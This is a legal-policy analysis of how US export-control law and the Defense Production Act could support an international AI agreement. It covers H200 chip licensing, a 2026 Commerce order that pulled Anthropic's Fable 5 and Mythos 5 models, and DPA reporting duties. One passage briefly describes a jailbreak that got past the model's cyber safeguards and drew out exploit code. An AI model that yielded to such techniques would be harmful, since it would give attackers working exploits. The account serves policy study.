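In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip at the time, to approved customers in China. This case shows how the parts of ECRA work together.

Suppose a Chinese cloud company orders a batch. Nvidia needs a license, and until January 2026 BIS reviewed such applications under a "presumption of denial," which in practice meant no. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on total processing performance and move less than 6,500 gigabytes per second to and from memory. To qualify, Nvidia has to certify, among other things, that:

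- filling the order will not delay American customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them
- the total performance of this model shipped to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received for use in the United States
- no military, intelligence or weapons user will get the chips or remote access to them
- the buyer screens its own customers, and Nvidia has given BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places
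- a buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on the weights of models trained on them, meaning the numbers that make up a trained model, to users BIS does not know about, unless BIS agrees

The second certification resembles a ratio in an arms control treaty. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could ship up to 500,000 to China. The cap applies separately to each chip model and counts all American sales since the model came out, so it limits China's share of particular products but not its total compute.

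The chips then travel from Taiwan to the United States, because the rule covers only exports from American soil. The same chip shipped directly from Taiwan would still face the presumption of denial. Before the batch can go to China, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than Nvidia stated.

BIS expected the policy to bring in about 100 more license applications a year, but a license does not guarantee a sale. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had already said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

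Nvidia's duties continue after delivery. Under ECRA's penalty section, a company's statements to BIS remain in effect, and the company must report any important change in writing as soon as it learns of one. BIS can subpoena records and check shipments after they arrive. A willful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for a person, up to 20 years in prison. For other violations, the civil fine is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also revoke the license or bar the company from exporting, which a chipmaker would probably fear more than the fine.

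It is hard to prove that a seller broke the law, because much depends on what the seller knew. In December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, about chips smuggled into China and about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. The chairman, Tim Scott, described intermediaries in third countries and remote access as further ways around the controls (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that days earlier, after 11 hours of questions, Huang had conceded that some Nvidia chips ended up in China. His defense is that Nvidia did not know. A Republican senator has therefore demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company, which would show what it had been told.

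### The 25 percent payment

In his announcement, Trump set the condition that the government would receive 25 percent. BIS's rule does not mention this payment, which the government collects as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing. Trump imposed the tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security.

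The administration probably used a tariff law because ECRA provides that "No fee may be charged in connection with" an application for an export license. In an earlier deal, in August 2025, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from weaker chips sold to China. Several former officials pointed to ECRA's ban on fees, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025), and a BIS official said that the licenses themselves did not mention the payment. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi asked what legal authority the administration had for the deal, and argued that putting a price on security concerns signaled to China and American allies that those concerns were negotiable.

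Whether a tariff avoids the ban depends on how broadly "in connection with" applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) found no court decision on the point. Opponents can note that Trump imposed the tariff one day before BIS's rule took effect, and on the same chips that the rule made exportable. Defenders can answer that the tariff might also apply to some chips that stay in the United States, and that an American-made chip could go to China without it. They could add that the ban covers the "submission, processing, or consideration" of applications, which suggests paperwork charges. Opponents seem to have the better argument, because BIS will not license the sale unless a laboratory tests the chips in the United States, and importers cannot bring chips from Taiwan to the laboratory without paying the tariff.

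Section 232 is a doubtful basis too. It authorizes tariffs, as the Supreme Court noted when it ruled against Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026. But its purpose is to adjust imports, and Trump exempted chips for American data centers, research, startups, consumer products and most other domestic uses. It is unclear whether the tariff will apply to any chip that stays in the country. If it doesn't, it has little to do with the threat the Commerce Department identified, which was dependence on foreign factories.

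The most serious objection is constitutional, because Congress could fix the other two by amending the statutes. The Constitution's Export Clause forbids taxes and duties on goods that leave any state for export. The Supreme Court has used the clause to strike down taxes on shipping documents and on marine insurance for exports, since both directly burdened exporting, but it has upheld a general income tax on a company that mainly exported. The chip tariff is formally a tax on imports, but few of these chips would enter the country if BIS did not require the test. The government could defend the charge as a fee for its services only if the amount roughly matched their cost, and 25 percent of a chip's value is probably more than testing costs.

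A court may never decide whether these payments are legal. Nvidia could probably sue, but if it won, the government could refuse the licenses. In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware over the payments, but they asked only for access to its records. An agreement with China that relied on such a payment could last for years on a weak legal basis because the companies that pay would rather make the sales than sue.

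### License conditions as a way to verify

The conditions on an H200 sale include no check on where the chip is after delivery. BIS relies mostly on certifications by the seller, which relies on what the buyer tells it. If an agreement required governments to count and locate chips, the US government would have to do more than this. ECRA gives it most of the authority it would need, at least for chips abroad.

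Section 4813 lets BIS impose conditions on "United States persons and foreign persons" when it grants a license, and obtain whatever information it needs to carry out the act. It could use these powers to require a buyer to report every six months how many chips it holds, in which buildings and for which customers. It could also require sellers to ship only chips that can confirm their location. For example, a server at a known place could send the chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. This could distinguish Malaysia from northern China, but it would not identify the building. A buyer that sent false reports would break American law, and BIS could deny it further chips.

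ECRA also authorizes checks before BIS grants a license and after the goods ship. But the act limits BIS's investigations abroad to what "applicable law" allows, and an American official has no right to enter a data center in Shanghai without China's permission. In an agreement, the other government could promise to let inspectors in, which the statute cannot require it to do.

A condition can apply only to a sale that requires a license, but BIS can change which sales require one. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. It exempted companies headquartered in the United States on condition that the exporter files reports. An agreement on counting chips could make wider use of this arrangement, which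 in effect waives a license requirement in return for information.

Sharing the information with another government would be a separate problem. ECRA protects licensing data from public release unless the commerce secretary finds that release is in the national interest. The protected material includes information "obtained or furnished in connection with any international agreement," so Congress seems to have expected some exchange with other countries. But the provision does not plainly authorize BIS to give a foreign government an individual company's sales records, and lawyers would want a firmer legal basis before the United States promised to do so in an agreement.

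ECRA provides very little authority over chips that Americans buy and use at home. The act defines an export as a shipment out of the United States or a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country (a "deemed export"). An in-country transfer must take place within a *foreign* country. If Nvidia sells 100,000 chips to a data center in Texas and the owner trains a model on them, there is no export, reexport or in-country transfer for BIS to license.

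BIS has one indirect way to count chips in the United States. A seller that wants to export H200s to China must first tell BIS how many it has shipped to US commercial customers. This gives the government a total for one product, but no names or locations. BIS could try to make a list of domestic buyers a condition of every export license. It could fairly argue that the records would help it catch smugglers who buy chips in the United States before shipping them abroad.

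A cap on domestic training would be much harder to defend as a condition of a chip export license. A court would probably question the connection between a training run in Texas and a chip shipment to China. A chipmaker also does not control what its customers compute. An AI developer controls its own training runs, but it may never export chips, and would then have no chip license to which BIS could attach the cap.

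## Export controls on AI models and remote access

Most AI developers let people in other countries use their models over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated that use as an export and relied on ECRA to force Anthropic to withdraw its two newest Claude models within hours. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order showed that the department can get a model withdrawn quickly, but its legal authority to do so is much less clear, because the order lasted 18 days and no court ruled on it.

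### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable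 way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Both sides trace the letter to a "jailbreak," a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards, but they disagree about how serious it was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's side as described by David Sacks, by then the former White House adviser on AI. By his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. He described the order as a reluctant last resort after Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or pull the model. An unnamed official gave a similar account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, a separate reason that fixing the jailbreak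 would not have addressed.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) first said that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, added that Amazon researchers had found the technique and that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Neither statement addresses the claim that Anthropic refused to pull the model.

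Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but they are specific enough for others to check, and the government has published no evidence of its own. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks," as S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's original and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, their findings make the order harder to defend on the facts, though they may not have assessed how dangerous the model would be if someone got past the safeguards.

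The government then withdrew the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He cited "diversion risks" and the safeguards against them, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was back online the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

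### The letter and its two legal grounds

The June order was an "is informed" letter, a tool BIS had used fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Anthropic could apply for a license, but it had to comply in the meantime. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

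Kessler testified that the order did not go through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but BIS can impose a new license requirement by letter without their formal approval. BIS can therefore act quickly, but the officials who would know whether an order conflicts with a promise to another government may not see it before it is issued.

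One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was a BIS regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The regulation covers any item subject to the export regulations, even if it is not on a control list. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws gives some factual basis for finding such a risk.

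The regulation names particular countries, but the letter covered all countries. Commerce could argue that an order limited to Chinese and Russian users could be evaded, since a Chinese agent can open an account through Canada. This is reasonable for an online service, but it does much less to explain why Anthropic's own researchers needed a license.

The other ground was section 4817 of ECRA, which lets Commerce place "interim controls" on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A powerful AI model fits that description fairly well, and the word "interim" suggests that Congress expected some controls to come before a full rule. But in a June 18 letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House pointed out that section 4817 has its own interagency and public notice process.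 They asked whether Commerce had followed it before identifying the two models as an emerging technology. Kessler later answered that "is informed" letters do not need interagency review, which may be enough for the military intelligence rule but does not explain how Commerce could skip a step that Congress wrote into section 4817.

### Is using a model an export?

Both grounds let Commerce control exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. The order was therefore lawful only if Anthropic exported something when a foreigner used Fable. That export could be the model's weights, its answers, or access to it.

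Export law fits model weights best. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, so sending them abroad is much like sending a confidential design. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The Trump administration never enforced that control, and BIS's November 2026 rule deleted the category, as Morrison Foerster notes. BIS could still control weights by letter, because the military intelligence rule does not depend on the list.

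The weights of Fable and Mythos never left Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that a control on the weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, not ordinary users. Those employees may include people needed to fix the problem the government was worried about.

The regulations also exempt published software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption because so many people could use Fable. The argument seems weak for a model whose weights are secret, because customers received only its answers. It would be much stronger for an open-weight model, which the developer posts online for anyone to download. Once the weights are published, the government probably can no longer require a license under ECRA, so an agreement covering such models would have to take effect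 before publication.

Rozenshtein's best argument for the government is that Fable's answers might themselves be controlled exports, whether or not the user is considered to have received the model. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Some software and equipment for cyberattacks is controlled, so if Fable gave a user in another country detailed instructions for building it, that might be a controlled export.

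This argument supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick sent. Someone who asks Fable to summarize a lease receives nothing that helps with a cyberattack. To block everyone, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be relied on to stop the dangerous answers, which is disputed. The letter also named the models, not their answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Mayer Brown notes that the regulations use "required" where the statute uses "necessary," so Commerce would need to connect the models to such an item under either text.

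The letter restricted access. For foreigners inside the United States, the deemed export rule applies. It treats a release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer from India reads a controlled chip design at an American company, the release counts as an export to India.

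A "release" has to reveal the technology to the person. BIS said in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that having only potential access to technology is not one. A person who uses Fable types a question and reads an answer without seeing the weights, the source code or the model's design.

BIS had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that cloud computing is generally a service and not an export. All three opinions were still on its website in June 2026. As Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) summarizes the test, a company could host software on an American server and let people abroad use it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology. Nearly everyone who used Fable used it this way, unless its answers count as controlled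 technology.

Commerce would probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic would struggle to deny this risk because it has often warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models this way. If enough answers let a competitor rebuild much of the model, the government could argue that access eventually releases the technology.

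The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but the regulations still exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. The essay argues that if the possibility of reverse engineering does not count as a release, the possibility of distillation should not either.

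The analogy is good, but it helps users in the United States more than users abroad. The exclusion applies only to deemed exports, meaning releases inside the country, and BIS treats sending object code to another country as an export. A programmer in Toronto who lost access to Fable would therefore do better to rely on the cloud opinions. Distillation takes so many queries that it would justify a limit on mass querying more easily than a ban on a customer's first query.

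Rozenshtein called the legal framework "at least" plausible on its face, but he wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess at its grounds. He too thought it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. The letter made that broad claim and based it on a regulation about a handful of countries, so the essay's doubts are more persuasive for this order. A letter limited to weights, or to a defined set of dangerous answers, would have been much easier to defend.

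### The lawsuit that ended too soon

The only challenge to the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that had built its software for lawyers on Fable. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. On June 23 it sued in federal court in Washington, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential."

According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the order went beyond ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies act. TechRadar's *Way out of line* reports that Legion also argued that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. That is probably true, but it would not have won the case alone, because the military intelligence rule also covers items without a specific classification. Legion's better argument was that Commerce had no power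 over this kind of access.

Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a suspension in the meantime. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing over the order. ECRA limits judicial review, so a court might not have been able to review such a letter.

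### The powers Congress has considered adding

Members of Congress had been trying to fill gaps in this area before the order. The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 House bill that did not become law, would have amended ECRA to let BIS require licenses for exports of certain AI systems. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in a summary that BIS lacked "clear legal authority" to control the transfer of AI systems, and warned that an American company could sell its most powerful system to China without applying for a license.

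The Remote Access Security Act addresses cloud access directly. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025. Their announcement, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator McCormick, 2025), said that ECRA does not explicitly address remote access. The House passed its own version 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate received that bill the next day and referred it to the Banking Committee. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* listed no further action as of June 2026.

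The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the commerce secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The text does not require the foreign person to be abroad, so it would seem to cover a foreign student in Boston who uses a controlled model running in Oregon. Commerce would then no longer have to argue that the student had received a "release." The secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations but would not need their approval.

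Critics of the June order treat these bills as evidence that BIS lacked the power it used. The evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to settle a doubt or push an agency to act, and a bill that has passed only one house does not change what ECRA meant when Congress enacted it in 2018. The sponsors also had reason to stress the gap in BIS's authority, although BIS described much the same gap in its own cloud opinions and was not promoting a bill.

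Two weeks after the order, lawmakers were still describing a gap. On June 26, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill concerns foreigners who rent advanced chips rather than those who use finished models, but both activities raise the same legal question about remote access.

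BIS's November rule narrowed the remote-access gap for chips without classifying chip rental as an export. It requires a license for overseas data centers that provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance, about 760 H200s' worth, to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the owner starts serving such customers later, and data centers that already served them have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

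This approach has a stronger legal basis than the June letter because it requires a license for the movement or transfer of hardware abroad. But the new rule does not appear to cover a cloud company that buys chips in Texas, keeps them there and rents them to a customer in Shanghai, because no chip crosses a border. The Remote Access Security Act would cover that arrangement.

### What an agreement could use

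The June order is the closest example of how the United States could keep a promise to other governments to withdraw any AI model that joint testing found to be dangerous. Commerce removed a model from the world market in an evening, without a new statute or a public rule, and later restored access for selected users in stages. It could do this again while a court considered whether the order was legal, unless a judge suspended it.

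The other countries in the agreement might lose access too. The order cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, while the institute was evaluating the two systems. If an agreement relied on joint testing, Commerce would need to exempt the foreign testers from the start, with an exemption like the one it gave approved users of Mythos on June 26.

The order also gave the government something to bargain with. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to security commitments before Commerce lifted the order. The company has said it will give officials earlier access to its most capable models, share new findings about jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government testing. A president could use promises like these to supply the test results and incident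 reports that an international agreement required, even though ECRA does not plainly let BIS demand them from every developer.

Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July, when he said that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June 2 executive order on AI. But commitments made under such a threat are reliable only while the threat is credible. A developer with a strong case and a board willing to wait through litigation might sue next time, and a ruling that remote use is not an export would remove much of the government's leverage over the whole industry.

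Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. Use of a model within the United States by a US citizen or permanent resident is not an export, and the letter did not forbid it. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect information on citizenship and nationality. A developer that can verify nationality could obey the same letter and keep serving every American customer. An "is informed" letter could therefore become a less effective way to recall a model as companies get better at verifying nationality. If an agreement required a dangerous model to be unavailable everywhere, ECRA would not provide a legal basis for cutting off US citizens and permanent residents in the United States.

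Export controls are even less able to limit training, because American employees who train a model in an American data center do not release anything to a foreign person, however large the model is. An order like the June one could slow training by barring foreign researchers from the weights, and the delay might be serious at some laboratories. But it would have the greatest effect on companies with many foreign staff, and a laboratory with enough American engineers could exceed any agreed limit without breaking the order. The Remote Access Security Act would not change this, because it also regulates only foreign persons.

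The ENFORCE Act might have come closer to authorizing a cap on domestic training. It would have extended BIS's power over the activities of "United States persons" to cover work on certain AI systems, and ECRA lets BIS use that power wherever those people are. Read literally, that could include engineers training a model in Texas. But the House committee's examples all involved Americans working with foreign laboratories, and a court might well refuse to read an export law as authorizing a domestic cap without clearer words from Congress.

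## The Defense Production Act

Export controls give the government almost no power over a company that trains a model in Texas with American staff. The DPA applies inside the country, so a president's lawyers would probably turn to it next. Congress passed it in 1950 to supply the Korean War, and later presidents have used it for missiles, vaccines and baby formula. The act gives the government strong authority to find out what AI companies are doing, but little to stop them.

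### What counts as national defense

The Act's powers depend on its definition of "national defense," which Congress has widened several times. In 1950 the definition covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center (Mehra 2025, *Executive Orders on AI*). The definition now also includes homeland security, space, stockpiling and "any directly related activity." Critical infrastructure means physical or computer systems so vital that losing them would cripple national security, the economy or public health.

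Advanced AI fits this definition fairly easily, since the armed forces buy it and some models can find flaws in the software that runs power grids. An international agreement fits less well, because the definition mentions other countries only as recipients of American assistance and, unlike ECRA, does not mention carrying out international commitments. A president could use the DPA to keep a promise that also served American defense, but would probably need another source of authority to make the promise.

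Four of the Act's powers bear on the six obligations an agreement might contain:

| Power | What the president can do | Obligations it could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Section 101, priorities and allocations | Put some orders ahead of others, and distribute scarce materials, services and facilities | Chip exports, when chips are scarce at home; a training cap only on a very aggressive reading |
| Title III, funding | Lend, subsidize and buy in order to expand production | Chip counts and training reports, from companies that take the money |
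| Section 705, information | Demand reports and records, and inspect premises | Chip counts, training reports and test results; inspections by American officials |
| Section 708, voluntary agreements | Approve agreements among competitors and protect them from antitrust suits | A training cap, shared incidents and shared test results, if the companies consent |

### The duty to report large training runs

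Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from any person, as necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. President Biden relied on it in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports on "dual-use foundation models," meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Developers had to report:

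- what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the process
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior

Anyone who acquired or owned a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

BIS began with a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, which it sent to companies it had identified as developing such models. In September it proposed a permanent system in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A company would have had to report if it did either of these things, or planned to within six months:

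- train a model with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros)
- build or own a cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10^20 operations per second, with its machines linked at over 300 gigabits per second

The second threshold equals about 100,000 Nvidia H200 chips, based on Nvidia's published figures for 16-bit calculations. Companies would have reported every quarter and been required to answer detailed follow-up questions from BIS within 30 days.

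Because many developers rent their chips, the two thresholds would have let the government check a developer's report of a training run against the cluster owner's report of the machines. At full speed, a cluster exactly at the threshold would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster a tenth of that size would take about four months. Its owner would not have had to report it, although the developer would have had to report the run. An agreement to count every large group of chips would therefore need a lower threshold for clusters, which BIS could set because section 705 doesn't specify one.

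Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and BIS never finalized the proposed rule. No court had ruled on the reporting duty. Section 705 did not change, so a later president could order the same reports again while the section remains in force.

### Whether the Act is "about production, not restriction"

Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbyists questioned whether Biden could use the DPA this way. Two of their objections were that AI was not a national emergency and that the Act is about production, not restriction. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organization, calls both objections "legally dubious." The first fails because section 705 does not require a national emergency.

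Mehra argues the production objection more fully. The Act's declaration of policy concerns adequate productive capacity and supply, and the steps it lists include stockpiling materials and developing substitutes for critical items. Past presidents mostly used the Act to obtain physical goods in a crisis. Mehra argues that Biden's order instead required information about possible future dangers, and about harms such as fraud and discrimination that have no direct link to defense. On this view, the reporting duty continued a recent trend of presidents stretching the Act, which they had already applied to meatpacking plants and baby formula.

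The text of the Act weakens this argument. Section 705 grants the power to collect information, and Congress expressly included studies of what American industry can do for national defense. Mehra accepts that Biden "plausibly derived" the authority for the disclosures from that section. The Act also restricts people directly in some provisions, such as Section 102, which prohibits hoarding materials that the president has designated as scarce.

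The Bureau of Industry and Security also wrote its proposed rule with the production objection in mind. It gave two reasons for the rule, both based on defense rather than fraud or discrimination. First, weapons makers were building AI into aircraft, tanks and missile launchers, so the government needed to know whether American companies could supply reliable and secure models. Second, the government wanted to know what dangerous abilities developers had found, in case it had to invest in defenses. A court would probably have accepted the first reason easily. The second is further from production, but it fits the part of the Act's definition of national defense that covers protecting critical infrastructure.

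LawAI had a different worry, which is harder to dismiss. A duty to report every quarter, indefinitely and in peacetime, was new. BIS has mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of particular industries, and its last one on AI was in 1994. A typical example is a survey of about 500 manufacturers on 3D printing for defense, which the Pentagon announced in November 2026, according to Newsroom America. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush objected even to collecting ordinary industrial data this way in peacetime. His remark does not bind anyone, and the section's reference to "the keeping of such records" suggests that Congress expected some duties to last. Still, the novelty of the quarterly duty would give a challenger an argument.

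For an international agreement, the most important limit on section 705 is that the information collected must help the government administer the DPA. BIS could require reports that it needed for its own defense planning, but probably not reports that it wanted only to pass on to China. The section's confidentiality rules would be a further obstacle to sharing reports. The section also covers inspections of "premises or property," so American officials could visit a data center and check its records, but nothing in it plainly lets the president send foreign inspectors instead.

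The maximum fine for refusing to provide information is also small, at $10,000, which a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run would hardly notice. The government would have to rely on court orders and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with it.

### Why allocation is a poor way to cap training

Section 101 grants two powers. The priorities power lets the government put a rating on an order, which the supplier must fill before unrated ones. Agencies issued more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a client alert from the law firm Haynes Boone. The allocations power is broader but used much less often. It lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense.

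LawAI's memo describes two ways to use these powers to limit AI. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its licensing conditions, or order other companies to put different work ahead of developing dangerous models. LawAI calls this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of the Act and thinks it unlikely.

The government has used the Act to restrict companies before. During the Korean War it rationed steel, copper and aluminum, which limited what civilian factories could make. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the Act's allocations power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval. LawAI overlooks this when it writes that no one has used the power since the Cold War ended. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) counts the allocation of medical supplies among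 FEMA's "sometimes novel" uses of the Act. A president could try to restrict exports of AI chips in the same way during a shortage, though ECRA already provides a much firmer basis for doing so.

In both cases, the government took goods from one user to supply another. The steel went to weapons and the masks to American hospitals. A cap on training would forbid a calculation without supplying anything to anyone, and the chips might sit idle.

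The Act's conditions are a poor fit for a cap on how many chips an AI company can have. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the defense need cannot be met without seriously disrupting the normal market. Advanced chips might well pass the first test. The second concerns whether the armed forces are short of chips, while a cap responds to the danger that an AI company has too many.

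A determined president could claim a real shortage and divert chips from AI companies to the Pentagon. This would slow training, but the amount of compute removed would depend on the Pentagon's needs, so it would match an agreed cap only by luck. Rated orders have the same weakness because they delay a training run only if they fill the machines with other work. To keep the largest data centers busy this way, the government would have to buy most of their output.

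### The threat against Anthropic

The most serious attempt to use the Act against an AI company sought to expand the use of its model rather than restrict it. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum, and officials threatened to invoke the Act to force it to comply (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, Associated Press).

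Anthropic did not yield, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk instead of invoking the Act. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon was treating Claude as essential to national defense while also treating Anthropic as a danger to it.

The Pentagon would probably have relied on section 101. It could have argued that Anthropic already sold Claude to the government and had to fill a rated order for it. Anthropic could have answered that the Pentagon wanted a different product, one without the usual limits on use. The regulations let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale." Anthropic's usage policy is arguably one of those terms, though no court has decided whether it is.

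The threat shows the risk of relying on section 101 for an agreement on AI. The section is strongest when the government wants a company to deliver something, so a later president could cite it to order the training or deployment that an earlier one had promised to limit.

### Funding with conditions

Title III lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to help companies expand production needed for national defense. In 2023 Biden used it to support American production of printed circuit boards and advanced chip packaging. In 2025 the Pentagon used it to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, and was set to become its largest shareholder. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* describes an October 2026 plan to fund oil refining.

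LawAI notes that the government could write conditions into these contracts to help it track AI hardware. A chipmaker that wanted a subsidy might agree to report where its chips went, or to build in a way of confirming their location. Such conditions are legally safer than an order because the company agrees to them by contract.

Title III money would also reach few of the right companies. It can go only to businesses in the United States and Canada, and in some circumstances Britain and Australia. The president must usually find that the product is essential to national defense and that private industry will not supply it in time without help. This is hard to show for companies that already sell every chip they can make. Purchases and subsidies worth more than $50 million for one shortfall need an act of Congress, although presidents regularly waive this requirement.

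### A joint pause that antitrust law would otherwise forbid

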